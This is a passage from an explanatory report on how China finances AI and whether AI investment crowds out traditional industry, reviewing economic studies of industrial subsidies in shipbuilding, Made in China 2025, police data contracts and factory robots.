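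Company accounts show that spending has risen fast. Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2026, according to Caixin Global. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, gives a figure of 126 billion yuan for the whole financial year to March. But capital spending is an incomplete measure. In the same June quarter, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments, almost as much as its capital spending, and recorded them elsewhere in its accounts.

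All this is using up the companies' cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after running costs and investment. In the first half of 2026 they were 16 billion yuan short, according to Rhodium Group.

AI does not yet earn enough to close the financing gap. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that Chinese AI models bring in revenue at an annual rate of about $10.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the year's investment. This comparison somewhat understates the return on that investment, because a data centre lasts for several years and also earns money from cloud customers and better-targeted advertising. Tencent credits AI with some of the 22 percent rise in its advertising revenue in the second quarter. But price competition is severe. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's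 fell from 25 to 18 percent. These figures appear in 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese business site's digest of Rhodium's report and other data.

### Public money for chips, private money for models

The state invests mainly in hardware. According to 虎嗅网, guidance funds and other government investment vehicles have supplied 47 percent of the equity invested in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14 percent. In AI cloud services the government's direct share is about 30 percent. Companies that develop models or applications rely mostly on private investors.

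One reason is that a lender can take a building full of servers as security for a loan, while most of a model developer's value lies in what its researchers know. Chips also matter more than models for self-reliance. Rhodium Group expects state investment to stay focused on chips, even if it becomes more aggressive.

Model developers have had to turn to private funds and the stock market. Four of them, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised 9 billion yuan from private investment funds in 2025 and 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, though the 2026 figure includes share sales on the stock exchange. Such funding can shrink quickly. The STAR 50, a Shanghai index of technology shares, fell by 43 percent between late July and late November, according to Stan.

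Estimates of AI venture capital in China differ in amount, but all point to growth. PitchBook's *Where capital is flowing in China's AI market* (2026) records deals worth $10.5 billion in 2025 and $9.1 billion in 2026 up to 12 April. Bamboo Works puts the first quarter of 2026 alone at more than 110 billion yuan, or $16.2 billion. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) puts the city's share of the national total for the first half of the year at over 30 percent, which implies roughly 300 billion yuan nationwide. PitchBook probably leaves out deals that the other two include.

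Investment recorded as private can come from state money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). For example, a provincial fund may put money into a fund run by a private manager, who then chooses an AI start-up and buys shares in it. A database may record this as a private investment even though the province supplied the money. Developers can still be mainly privately financed if they get most of their money from technology companies, foreign investors or the stock market, which Chen's figure does not cover.

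### What counts as an AI company

The sums also depend on which companies count as AI. Beraja and colleagues found 1.4 million AI firms by searching companies' registered business descriptions for keywords that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, counted only 6,003 in September 2025, according to *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026).

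By the first count, government funds had backed 9,623 AI firms, more than existed in the whole country by the second. Some of these firms may have closed since, but a good part of the $184 billion probably went to companies that the Academy would not call AI companies. A maker of factory conveyor belts, for example, could have entered the data by listing "automation" in its registration, and would have had good reason to if local subsidies depended on the label.

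AI spending can also be counted as spending on traditional industry. When a steelworks buys an AI system to inspect its plates, the purchase normally counts as investment in steel. An apparent shift of money from traditional industry to AI can therefore be partly a change of labels, and AI investment in old factories can be missing from the AI totals.

Leasing also hides some spending. 虎嗅网 reports, using the Academy's data, that 54.3 percent of new computing centres in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases. Typically, a finance company buys the chips and the operator pays for them in instalments, so the purchase may not appear in the operator's own capital spending. The leases still carry risk, and 15 leasing companies suffered losses when a Sichuan company that had used its processors to raise money in this way went bankrupt.

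Other support does not appear as a payment. A data centre or chemical plant that gets cheap land and electricity reports lower costs, so the available figures miss much of the subsidy. Adding the totals for public and private investment would also count some of it twice, since the state-owned telecoms operators in Rhodium's survey are likely to carry out part of the 2-trillion-yuan data infrastructure plan.

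### AI beside manufacturing

Even in 2027, AI will account for only about 1.5 to 2 percent of Chinese investment, according to 虎嗅网. A rough comparison with manufacturing can start from Rhodium's figure of 1.3 trillion yuan for 2027 and assume that manufacturing makes up a quarter of all investment, close to its share of GDP.

- Total investment: 1.3 trillion ÷ 0.02 = 65 trillion yuan, or 1.3 trillion ÷ 0.015 = 87 trillion
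- Manufacturing at one quarter: about 16 to 22 trillion
- AI investment in 2026 as a share of that: 0.93 ÷ 22 = 4 percent, or 0.93 ÷ 16 = 6 percent

AI investment in 2026 would thus equal 4 to 6 percent of manufacturing investment, or 3 to 4 percent if manufacturing's true share of investment is a third. These percentages only compare the sizes of the two, because most data centres belong to the service sector and are not part of manufacturing investment.

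AI investment in China is set to rise by about 470 billion yuan in 2026. In the first seven months of the year, total investment in the country was lower than a year earlier, but investment in information services, microchips and circuit boards rose sharply, according to BOFIT.

### Whether AI crowds out traditional industry

On 3 November 2026 Xiao Yuanqi, deputy head of China's banking regulator, told a conference in Hong Kong that AI investment had become "overly concentrated". He argued that the capital pouring into technology and a few leading companies raises borrowing costs for traditional industries, which can then reinvest less and become riskier to lend to (AsiaOne, *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says*, 2026).

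Economists call this crowding out, when investment in one sector makes capital scarcer or more expensive for others. Xiao was describing global investment, according to *国家金融监督管理总局副局长肖远企：AI泡沫长期可被市场消化* (李, 2026). His claim could therefore hold for the United States but not for China.

AI debt could plausibly make credit more expensive for other companies in the United States, where technology companies have turned to the bond market. Their bond issues exceeded $100 billion in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Five of the largest raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, by Rhodium's count. Investors have become choosier, and their orders for these bonds fell from nearly $5 for every dollar on sale in February to less than $2 in July. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes fears that AI debt will crowd out other borrowers.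 Showing that AI has raised costs for steelmakers or textile firms would require data on what they pay for credit.

China's loan market shows little sign that AI companies are crowding out factories. If AI companies were taking credit that factories wanted, factories would borrow less and pay higher interest rates. Lending has shrunk, but interest rates have also fallen, as happens when borrowers are scarce. Wright (2026), in the Rhodium analysis *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay*, reports that banks made 58 percent of their loans in December 2025 at or below the benchmark rate of 3 percent. That share had more than doubled since 2020 and 2021, even though the benchmark had fallen. Wright attributes this to banks finding fewer clients who are willing to pay more.

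AI companies also appear to borrow too little to crowd out traditional industries. New lending fell from over 24 trillion yuan a year in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion. Even if the AI companies had borrowed all of their 932 billion yuan from Chinese banks, that would be only 6 percent of the lower figure. They borrow much less because they also use their own cash and sell shares. ByteDance raised its $29.6 billion loan offshore, so it did not draw mainly on the yuan deposits that would otherwise finance a textile mill. Lenders offered more than ByteDance had first asked for and accepted a lower margin than on its previous loan, which suggests that credit was not scarce.

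Some manufacturers could still have trouble borrowing despite low average interest rates. Wright attributes part of the fall in rates to a growing share of loans to state-owned enterprises, which can press banks for better terms. A small private clothing maker may not get those terms, or may not get a loan. If so, its main rivals for credit are state-owned companies and heavily indebted local governments, to which banks lend partly to keep them from collapse. A good test would compare the interest rates that similar private factories pay in cities with many new data centres and in cities with few.

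AI may compete with older industries more directly for components. Memory-chip makers have shifted capacity to AI servers, and the price of ordinary computer memory has risen sharply, according to BOFIT. As a result, a company that builds machine tools or washing machines with electronic controls must pay more for memory, even if it can borrow cheaply.

AI and traditional industries probably also compete for public money. Government income from taxes, fees and land sales fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan in 2025. Wright notes that this drop was larger than that year's estimated investment in AI and robotics hardware. When a city's income falls, handing out computing vouchers leaves it with less for grants to its textile mills. China does not publish a breakdown of local spending that would show how often cities have favored AI in this way.

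## Firm studies and economic models of what subsidies achieve

Even a full account of spending would not show what the money achieved. A steelworks that becomes more efficient after receiving a grant might have improved without it, so economists try to estimate what would have happened if the government had not paid. They have done little of this work on China relative to the scale of its policy. Schindowski and colleagues consider systematic study of the subject to be at an early stage. The company data in the main studies mostly end by 2018.

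Whether a subsidy succeeds also depends on its goal. A grant that keeps 500 people at work in an old mill may succeed as employment policy while lowering the mill's productivity.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Selection bias arises when the companies that get a subsidy already differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Suppose a city gives grants to robot makers whose sales would have grown by 8 percent without them, and the grants raise this to 9 percent. Other companies grow by 3 percent. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the grants added 6 percentage points to growth, when they added 1.

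The comparison can also understate what a subsidy achieves. Suppose the city rescues textile mills whose sales would have fallen by 4 percent, and its money limits the fall to 1 percent. The rescue improves sales by 3 points, yet the mills still do 4 points worse than the companies that grew by 3 percent. If officials tend to back rising AI companies and failing mills, a simple comparison will make the AI subsidies look more effective even where each yuan does more for the mills.

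Economists have several ways to reduce the bias. One is to match each subsidised company with an unsubsidised one of similar size, age and industry. This works only if they can observe everything that influenced the officials' choices. Another is regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above and below a cut-off for selection. If applicants need 70 points to win a grant, those with 71 and 69 are probably much alike, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the grant.

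The choice of method can change the result. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two sets of studies of Innofund, a national fund for small technology companies. Guo, Guo and Jiang used matching and found that grants led to more patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman applied regression discontinuity to the fund's internal records and found no effect on patents, survival or venture funding. The second design is more convincing for applicants near the funding cut-off, but it provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who scored far above it.

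Neither method accounts for harm to competitors. If a subsidised factory takes 10 million yuan of orders from an unsubsidised one, the gap between them widens by 20 million, although the country gains nothing overall.

### Capital in the wrong place

Misallocation means that labour or capital is used by firms that produce less with it than other firms would. Suppose a bank could lend 100 million yuan to a maker of industrial sensors that would earn 12 percent a year with the money. Officials instead steer it to a project that earns 6 percent, such as a surplus data centre or an outdated blast furnace.

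- Sensor maker: 100 million × 0.12 = 12 million yuan a year
- Favoured project: 100 million × 0.06 = 6 million yuan a year
- Lost output: 6 million yuan a year

In an economy that had been producing 500 million yuan a year, the same labour and capital would now produce 1.2 percent less. This loss is easy to overlook because the sensor factory was never built, and the favoured project looks like a success. If it pays only 4 percent interest, it reports a profit of 2 million yuan and hires staff.

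A second loan of this kind would probably cost more than the first. Returns in the favoured use fall as it receives more capital, so the additional capital would earn less than 6 percent, and the sensor industry would have to give up projects that earn more than 12 percent.

Subsidies can also correct misallocation. Banks may refuse to lend to the sensor maker because it is small, private and has no land to offer as security. A government guarantee that moved the 100 million yuan back to it would add 6 million yuan a year. The effect of a subsidy on productivity therefore depends on which companies receive it.

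### Direct subsidies to listed companies

Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. Branstetter and colleagues used the disclosures of all non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2007 to 2018, nearly 30,000 annual observations in total. The subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion over the period.

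They first estimated total factor productivity with an equation for each industry:

log sales = constant + *b* × log workers + *c* × log assets + *d* × log materials + productivity

For makers of metal products, *b* is 0.11, *c* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.59, so a company that uses 10 percent more materials can expect nearly 6 percent more sales. Productivity is the part of sales not accounted for by inputs, so a steelmaker is more productive than its industry's average if it sells more than would be expected from its workers, assets and materials.

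Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between companies. In this comparison, a company whose productivity was 10 percent higher one year received about 0.4 percent less in subsidies the next. Subsidies rose much more with size, by almost 8 percent for 10 percent more assets. Private companies also received more if they were more profitable or had more workers.

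Subsidised companies did not catch up in productivity afterwards. Doubling a company's subsidy was associated with about 0.8 percent lower productivity in the same year, and a similar drop the year after. These differences are small, but a policy meant to raise productivity should be associated with higher productivity.

Part of the negative link may come from governments rescuing struggling companies. The comparison accounts for fixed differences between companies, but not for a sudden fall in orders, which could both lower a company's productivity and bring in a grant. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive for reasons like this. They also measured sales in yuan, adjusted for average prices in each industry. A factory that produced more cloth but cut its price below its competitors' could therefore appear less productive, which is a problem in industries with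 price wars.

The stated purpose of a subsidy made little difference. The researchers used a language model to sort about 500,000 subsidy records by purpose and checked the results by hand. Grants for research and innovation did not raise productivity or research spending by a statistically significant amount. Grants for industrial upgrading and new equipment, which older manufacturers are most likely to use, were associated with slightly higher research spending in the same year but no clear gain in productivity. Many records were too vague to classify, so these results cover only companies that explained what the money was for.

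Interviews with consultants and managers in three eastern cities suggest one reason. Many companies hire agents who find subsidies, fill in the forms and keep a percentage of whatever they win. Managers may barely know what a grant was for, and have no need to change their plans to get it.

The clearest benefit was to employment. For a company with 10,000 workers, doubling the subsidy was associated with about 34 more jobs that year. The effect later reversed, and Branstetter and colleagues suspect that some companies hire temporarily to qualify for subsidies. They see a parallel with Japan, where an influential 1996 study by Beason and Weinstein found no link between industrial policy and productivity growth. Japanese officials had promoted rising industries, but political pressure to protect jobs and weak companies had shifted money away from those industries.

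### Made in China 2025

An average across all subsidies could hide the effects of a well-designed programme. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore studied the 2015 plan for ten advanced sectors. The government never published a list of the companies it supported, and only 109 of about 286,000 subsidy records named the plan as the reason for payment. They therefore searched companies' annual reports and counted a manufacturer as a beneficiary once it had mentioned the plan. Their main sample covers 1,657 manufacturers from 2011 to 2018, including 718 beneficiaries.

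They used a method called difference-in-differences. If output per worker rises by 12 percent at the beneficiaries after the plan begins and by 10 percent at other manufacturers, the estimated effect of the plan is the difference, 2 percentage points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate rests on the assumption that output per worker would have changed at the same pace in both without the plan.

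| Outcome | Estimated effect of the plan | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for innovation | About 20 percent higher | Yes |
| Total subsidies | About 10 percent lower | No |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 0.45 percentage points higher | Yes |
| Output per worker | 2.6 percent lower | No |
| Total factor productivity | 1.1 percent higher | No |

The plan seems to have changed the kind of subsidy companies received more than the amount. The rise in research spending is fairly large, given that the average company in the sample spent 3.9 percent of its sales on research. But some of the rise may be ordinary expenses reclassified as research. An earlier study cited by Branstetter and colleagues found that many Chinese companies did this when it earned them a tax cut.

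The productivity estimate is not clearly different from zero, but this does not prove there was no effect. The usual margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of nearly 5 percent. The sample is too noisy to rule out a gain of 4 percent, which would matter a great deal to a manufacturer.

The patent results are less reliable because of selection. Beneficiaries were increasing their patents faster than other companies before they first mentioned the plan, and one ministry asked applicants for evidence of intellectual property. Patents therefore helped companies get into the programme and were also a possible result of it. In a brief on the 2024 version of the study, SCCEI adds that beneficiaries were also ahead in productivity and subsidies beforehand.

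Branstetter and Li's main findings held when they extended the data to 2021. When they instead counted every company in the targeted industries as a beneficiary, even the rise in innovation subsidies was no longer clear. They conclude that the plan's benefits were limited at best after accounting for the tariffs and export controls it helped to provoke.

### Shipbuilding, 2006 to 2013

Shipbuilding is on the official list of traditional industries, and economists have modeled China's policy for it in more detail than any other Chinese industrial policy discussed here. China built less than 10 percent of the world's ships around 2000. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 designated shipbuilding a strategic industry, twelve provinces named it a pillar industry, and within a few years China had overtaken Japan and South Korea.

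In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) combined data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 with a model of the yards' decisions. In each period of the model, a yard chooses how many ships to build, how much to invest and whether to close, while new firms decide whether to enter. The economists then simulated the world shipbuilding industry from 2006 to 2050 with and without Chinese subsidies.

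China did not publish the subsidies, so the economists inferred them from how shipyards' costs changed after 2006 and how they compared with costs abroad. They estimated subsidies of 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) from 2006 to 2013, when the whole Chinese industry had revenue of about 1,360 billion. Of the total, 431 billion was help for new yards to enter, such as cheap land, 156 billion was production subsidies and 37 billion was investment subsidies. Because the total is an estimate of how far policy lowered costs, it may include help that was not cash, such as simpler approval procedures for opening a yard.

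The shipbuilding policy achieved its output goals. It raised China's share of the world market by more than 40 percent and more than doubled the number of new yards, from 64 to 143. But about 70 percent of the additional Chinese production replaced ships that other countries would have built. Chinese yards gained 153 billion yuan in gross profit, a quarter of the estimated subsidies, while Japanese and South Korean yards lost 144 billion. Ship prices also fell, by almost 17 percent for bulk carriers after 2009. The lower prices saved the world's shipowners 290 billion yuan, but few of them were Chinese.

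In an economic model of Chinese shipbuilding, 100 yuan of subsidy added only 18 yuan to shipbuilders' profits over the long run. Running the model with and without each kind of support can show why the gain was so small.

| Simulated support | Additional profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All subsidies together | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only | 32 |
| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
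| Production and investment subsidies in the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
| The same spending in the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment subsidies for all yards after 2013 | 37 |
| The same kinds of support for the 56 most profitable yards only | 71 |

Entry subsidies performed badly because they attracted small shipyards with high costs. More than 80 percent of production subsidies went to yards more efficient than the median, compared with 49 percent of entry subsidies. Production and investment subsidies also helped yards grow and spread their costs over more ships. Combining all three was worse than using any one alone, because entry subsidies brought in inefficient yards and the other subsidies then kept them open.

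However, each yuan of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan. This helps to explain why such subsidies are popular with local officials, whose promotion has often depended on output and revenue, and who could meet all their targets with a policy that lost most of its money.

The timing of subsidies mattered because shipyards were almost full during the boom. To build more, they had to expand quickly and use expensive resources, and high prices attracted inefficient newcomers. In the slump, subsidies brought idle docks back into use. The government nevertheless paid out 90 percent of its support between 2006 and 2008. Without any subsidies, yards would have used about 19 percent more of their capacity in the slump because there would have been fewer yards.

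In 2013 the government issued standards for shipyards, and it later published a "White List" of yards that met them. This shifted support towards established yards, but only 31 of the 56 yards on the list were also among the 56 selected in the model by expected profits. State-owned yards were over-represented on the list.

Subsidies also return more when they have a fixed end date. With steady demand, permanent production and investment subsidies returned 47 yuan for every 100 yuan spent. Temporary subsidies returned 55 yuan, or 75 yuan when limited to productive shipyards. The best duration was three to five years, because shorter programmes gave yards too little time to invest and longer ones protected weak yards.

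The results are a warning for emerging industries, where local governments rely heavily on subsidies and land to help companies enter. AI investment is also booming, and developers already compete for scarce chips and engineers. More public money could therefore raise costs more than output, as it did when shipyards were full. The comparison is limited because a software start-up does not need a dock and costs much less to close than a shipyard.

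### Many recipients or a few

The shipbuilding results favour selective support, but *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015), a study of manufacturing as a whole, favours spreading it widely. The study uses data on all medium-sized and large enterprises in China from 1998 to 2007. It covers subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs, and measures competition with the Lerner index, which is based on how far prices exceed costs. Support was associated with faster productivity growth when it went to competitive sectors, was spread across more firms in a sector, or encouraged younger and more productive firms. An earlier version with the same title, by Dewatripont, Aghion and colleagues, describes a similar pattern for new products.

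The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated subsidies are by adding up the squares of each firm's share. If ten machine makers each get a tenth of the subsidies, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. All ten have lower costs, so each still has to improve to win customers from the others. If one gets 91 percent and the others 1 percent each, the index is about 0.83, and the favoured firm can relax because its competitors cannot match its prices.

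The two studies can be reconciled. A list of 56 efficient shipyards leaves plenty of competition, and the wasteful support in shipbuilding went mainly to firms that would not have existed without it. Subsidies may work best when they are open to many established competitors but depend on performance. Fair competition review pushes officials toward such subsidies by requiring objective conditions, but a city can meet that requirement and still reward new companies just for opening.

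Selection is also a concern here, because officials may have spread money widely in sectors that were already modernising quickly. The data end in 2007, before government funds became an important source of capital, so the finding applies more directly to subsidies for machinery makers than to a state shareholding in an AI developer.

### The cost to the whole economy

In *Industrial Policy in China*, the IMF economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate support at about 4 percent of GDP, using the accounts of listed companies and the national land registry. Cash subsidies are the largest part, at about 2 percent of GDP, followed by tax benefits at about 1.5 percent. Cheap land and cheap credit make up the rest.

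They also estimate that misallocation caused by industrial policy lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent. This means China produces about 1.2 percent less each year than it could with the same labour and capital, not that growth is 1.2 points lower every year. At the size of the economy in 2023, the loss would be about 1.5 trillion yuan a year.

The two estimates measure different things, so they should not be added together. The 4 percent is mostly a transfer from the state to companies, which can still spend the money. The 1.2 percent is lost output that nobody receives, like the 6 million yuan in the sensor maker example.

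The estimate supports the view that the combined policy lowers productivity across the whole economy, but it does not show how to divide subsidies between old industries and new ones. Chip plants and steelworks could both be too large, and the sensor maker that loses out could itself be an AI company.

### Government data and AI software

Developers of facial-recognition systems need many images of the same faces from different angles. Chinese police have such images because they run large networks of street cameras. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether companies that gained access to this data through police contracts later created more software for ordinary customers.

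Their design deals with selection bias better than most. A company that wins a police contract may have better engineers or connections than one that does not, so the economists compared contract winners with one another. They classed a contract as data-rich if the police agency was in a prefecture with more high-resolution cameras than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. Companies with data-rich contracts had access to far more video.

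Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial software products in the three years after the contract than companies with data-scarce ones, and they also produced more software for the government. The two groups had released software at a similar pace before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the police in well-equipped cities had picked faster-growing companies. The economists found that money, reputation, local connections and access to new customers did not explain the gap.

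A contract to build a police system can reduce a company's commercial output, because its programmers cannot build a shop's payment system at the same time. It can also increase that output, because the company can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both products. Here the second effect was stronger. Companies also learned to handle large datasets and released more software for storing and transmitting data, but this accounted for little of the commercial gain.

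The study is good evidence that data can work as a form of industrial policy, but weaker evidence about AI subsidies in general, because cash, unlike data, can't be used for two purposes at once. A count of software products is also a rough measure, as it was for the government funds. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in the previous year's version that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation, draw resources from other uses and infringe civil liberties.

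The industry ministry's goal of 100 high-quality industrial datasets relies on similar logic. If a model trained on defects at one steelworks also works at another, sharing the data could help both. But the police already held the video they shared, whereas most industrial data belong to companies, which may not want to reveal their defects to competitors.

Claims about how AI affects the companies that use it need the same scrutiny. China Telecom, which supplied the system at the Suzhou textile mill, reported that productivity was 20 percent higher after the mill installed it, but there was no similar mill without the system for comparison. A better test would compare mills that applied for computing vouchers and scored just above the qualifying mark with those that scored just below it. Ideally the test would run for several years, because a mill may need time to retrain staff and reorganise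 production.

### What these methods can miss

Defenders of industrial policy argue that a company's profits leave out much of what a country gains. Their first argument is about learning. A shipyard's tenth ship may cost less than its first because its workers have become more skilled. If only that yard benefits, it can borrow against its future profits and needs no subsidy. The case for public money is stronger when competitors also learn, for instance by hiring the yard's welders, because the yard cannot charge them for what they learn. Barwick and colleagues looked for industry-wide learning in shipbuilding and found no evidence of it.

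A second argument concerns spillovers to other industries. Barwick and colleagues found little sign that shipbuilding had helped steel or other domestic sectors, but they found that the larger world fleet lowered freight rates by 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion. The $144 billion is the value of the added trade, not China's gain from it. To cover the subsidies on its own, that gain would have to be about 8 percent of the added trade's value after all costs.

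The third argument is security. A domestic supplier works like insurance against a foreign embargo, so it can be worth having even if it is inefficient. The favoured project in the sensor-maker example costs the economy 6 million yuan a year. If it made a critical chip, and an embargo would otherwise cause 100 million yuan of damage, that cost would be justified once the chance of an embargo exceeded 6 percent a year. Economists have no reliable way to estimate that chance. In shipbuilding, production of military ships rose severalfold at state-owned yards that also built commercial ships, although Barwick and colleagues consider their data on this too limited for a firm conclusion.

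| Study | Main comparison | Gains it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Branstetter and colleagues | The same listed company with larger and smaller subsidies | Benefits to suppliers and customers; gains that take more than two years; security |
| Branstetter and Li | Manufacturers that mentioned the plan and those that did not | Progress that both groups share; later results; security |
| Aghion and colleagues | Productivity growth under different kinds of support and competition | Benefits to small firms and other sectors; security |
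| Barwick and colleagues | A simulated industry with and without subsidies | The value of naval capacity and of more trade, which they consider separately |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Output with and without misallocation | Future learning and innovation; security |
| Beraja and colleagues | Police contractors with more and less data | Effects of any police contract, such as revenue; benefits to users of the software |

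Comparing companies that benefited from Made in China 2025 with those that did not misses any progress the two groups share, which is the most important limitation in assessing the plan. If the plan created a good domestic supplier of machine parts and every manufacturer bought from it, both groups would improve and the comparison would not detect it. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* looks at whole sectors instead and finds that Chinese companies have narrowed the technological gap with foreign ones but still generally lag behind in most sectors. They advanced most where production needs a lot of capital, where there was a large and often state-supported market, or where no foreign company had yet established a lead.

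Sector studies have the opposite weakness. They include shared gains, but also everything else that happened in the sector, such as the growth of private demand and years of earlier investment. Companies can also advance technologically while spending so much that their productivity does not rise. Both sets of findings can therefore be true, because the plan may have helped China make more advanced goods without making the average supported company more efficient.

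### A yuan for AI and a yuan for older industries

None of these studies compares a yuan spent on AI with a yuan spent on traditional industry, and their results cannot be combined to make that comparison. Barwick and colleagues measure additional profit per yuan of subsidy, while Beraja and colleagues count software products per contract and put no price on the data. Shipyards also received their support between 2006 and 2013, under different market conditions from those AI companies face now.

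*Picking winners in China* (2017) compares industries with lower and higher levels of technology, using matching and data that follow companies over time. Subsidies reduced companies' economic performance in both groups, but they also promoted domestic innovation in the higher-technology industries. The findings did not support the expectation that a few subsidized companies would later produce very valuable inventions, which could have justified the lower efficiency.

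The study gives some reason to think that subsidies buy more innovation in advanced industries, but little reason to think they buy more efficiency there. It is weak evidence about AI, because high technology covers many other products and the study predates today's AI models. Sorting companies by sector also hides the use of AI in older industries.

To compare subsidies for AI development, AI adoption and ordinary new equipment directly, researchers would need a city that offered similar sums for each and chose recipients by a published score. They could then compare applicants just above and below each cut-off and calculate the additional output per yuan. They would also have to follow suppliers and competitors, since a new loom may help only one mill while a good AI inspection model could spread to hundreds.

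## Natural experiments on robots and factory jobs

Chinese governments have subsidised industrial robots for more than a decade, so economists have a longer record to study than they do for AI. An industrial robot is a machine that a factory can reprogram for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Robots spread much faster in some industries, and so in some cities, than in others. Economists treat this uneven spread as a natural experiment, in which events outside people's control expose some of them to a change and not others.

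### Subsidies to replace workers

In the 2010s many local governments ran programmes under the slogan "replace humans with machines" (机器换人). They paid part of the price of factories' robots and other automated equipment, at rates that varied by city and industry. Suppose a 200,000-yuan robot replaces a worker who costs 60,000 yuan a year. Leaving aside electricity and repairs, it pays for itself in 3.3 years, or in 2.8 years if the city covers 15 percent of the price.

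National leaders encouraged the programmes. Xi called for a robot revolution in 2014, and the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 provided billions of yuan for manufacturers to upgrade their equipment, according to *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024). Guangdong, a southern export province, promised to spend $150 billion on robots and innovation centres. That is three-fifths of *Red Ink*'s estimate of spending on all of China's industrial policy in 2019, so the pledge probably covered several years and included companies' own investment.

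Some of the reported results also need careful interpretation. Giuntella and colleagues cite a report that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015. China as a whole did not have two million industrial robots until 2024, so the figure must either be based on several workers per robot or include other machines. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016. A company can replace that many jobs without dismissing anyone by not refilling posts when people leave.

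Subsidies were only one reason for the robot boom. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) found in *The Rise of Robots in China* that the number of robots in use grew by an average of 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, roughly a 35-fold increase. They drew on a new survey of more than 2,000 manufacturers and 20,000 workers in five provinces. SCCEI's summary of their work, *Rise of the Robots in China*, lists subsidies as a cause alongside rising wages, a growing shortage of workers and the large share of cars and electronics in Chinese manufacturing. Some subsidised factories would therefore have bought the same robots anyway, and for them the subsidy changed who paid for the robots but not the number of jobs.

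Local governments now support companies that make robots as well as those that use them. Chen (2025) reports in *Financing, Subsidies Quietly Fuel Yangtze River Delta's Robotics Boom* that Shanghai wants its embodied-intelligence industry to exceed 50 billion yuan by 2027 and offers subsidies of up to 50 million yuan.

### How many robots China has

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) put the number operating in China at 2,027,000 in 2024. Adding the 2025 installations gives at most about 2.38 million, since factories also scrapped some old robots during the year.

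The figures by industry come from three sources that report the federation's data: Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) and Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

| Industry | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods and electronics | 96,400 | +16% |
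| Cars | 78,900 | +38% |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | +44% |
| Paper | – | +15% |
| Food and drink | – | −37% |
| Textiles | – | −92% |
| All industries | 354,000 | +20% |

The three largest buyers bought 72 percent of the robots. Machinery is on the official list of traditional industries, so older sectors have not missed out as a group. Robot installations in the food industry fell after rising 86 percent in 2024, but remained about 17 percent above their 2023 level.

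The collapse in textile robots is at odds with the policy of modernising every old industry. It is also at odds with the hopes of Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, who in Xinhua's *China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says* (2026) names textiles among the industries where robot use could grow. But a fall in robots does not prove that mills have stopped automating. A modern loom may run with hardly any staff, but it does not count as an industrial robot because it only weaves.

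The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029 because the population is ageing and workers are becoming scarce. It represents the robot industry, which has an interest in presenting robots as a remedy for labour shortages. The studies of exposed cities examine whether robots fill vacant jobs or displace workers.

### Measuring a city's exposure

The federation counts robots by country and industry but not by city. Economists therefore estimate each city's exposure from the industries it started with, a method that Acemoglu and Restrepo developed for the United States. Giuntella and colleagues adapted it to China:

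exposure of a city = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000 × robots in that industry nationwide per 1,000 of its workers in 2000)

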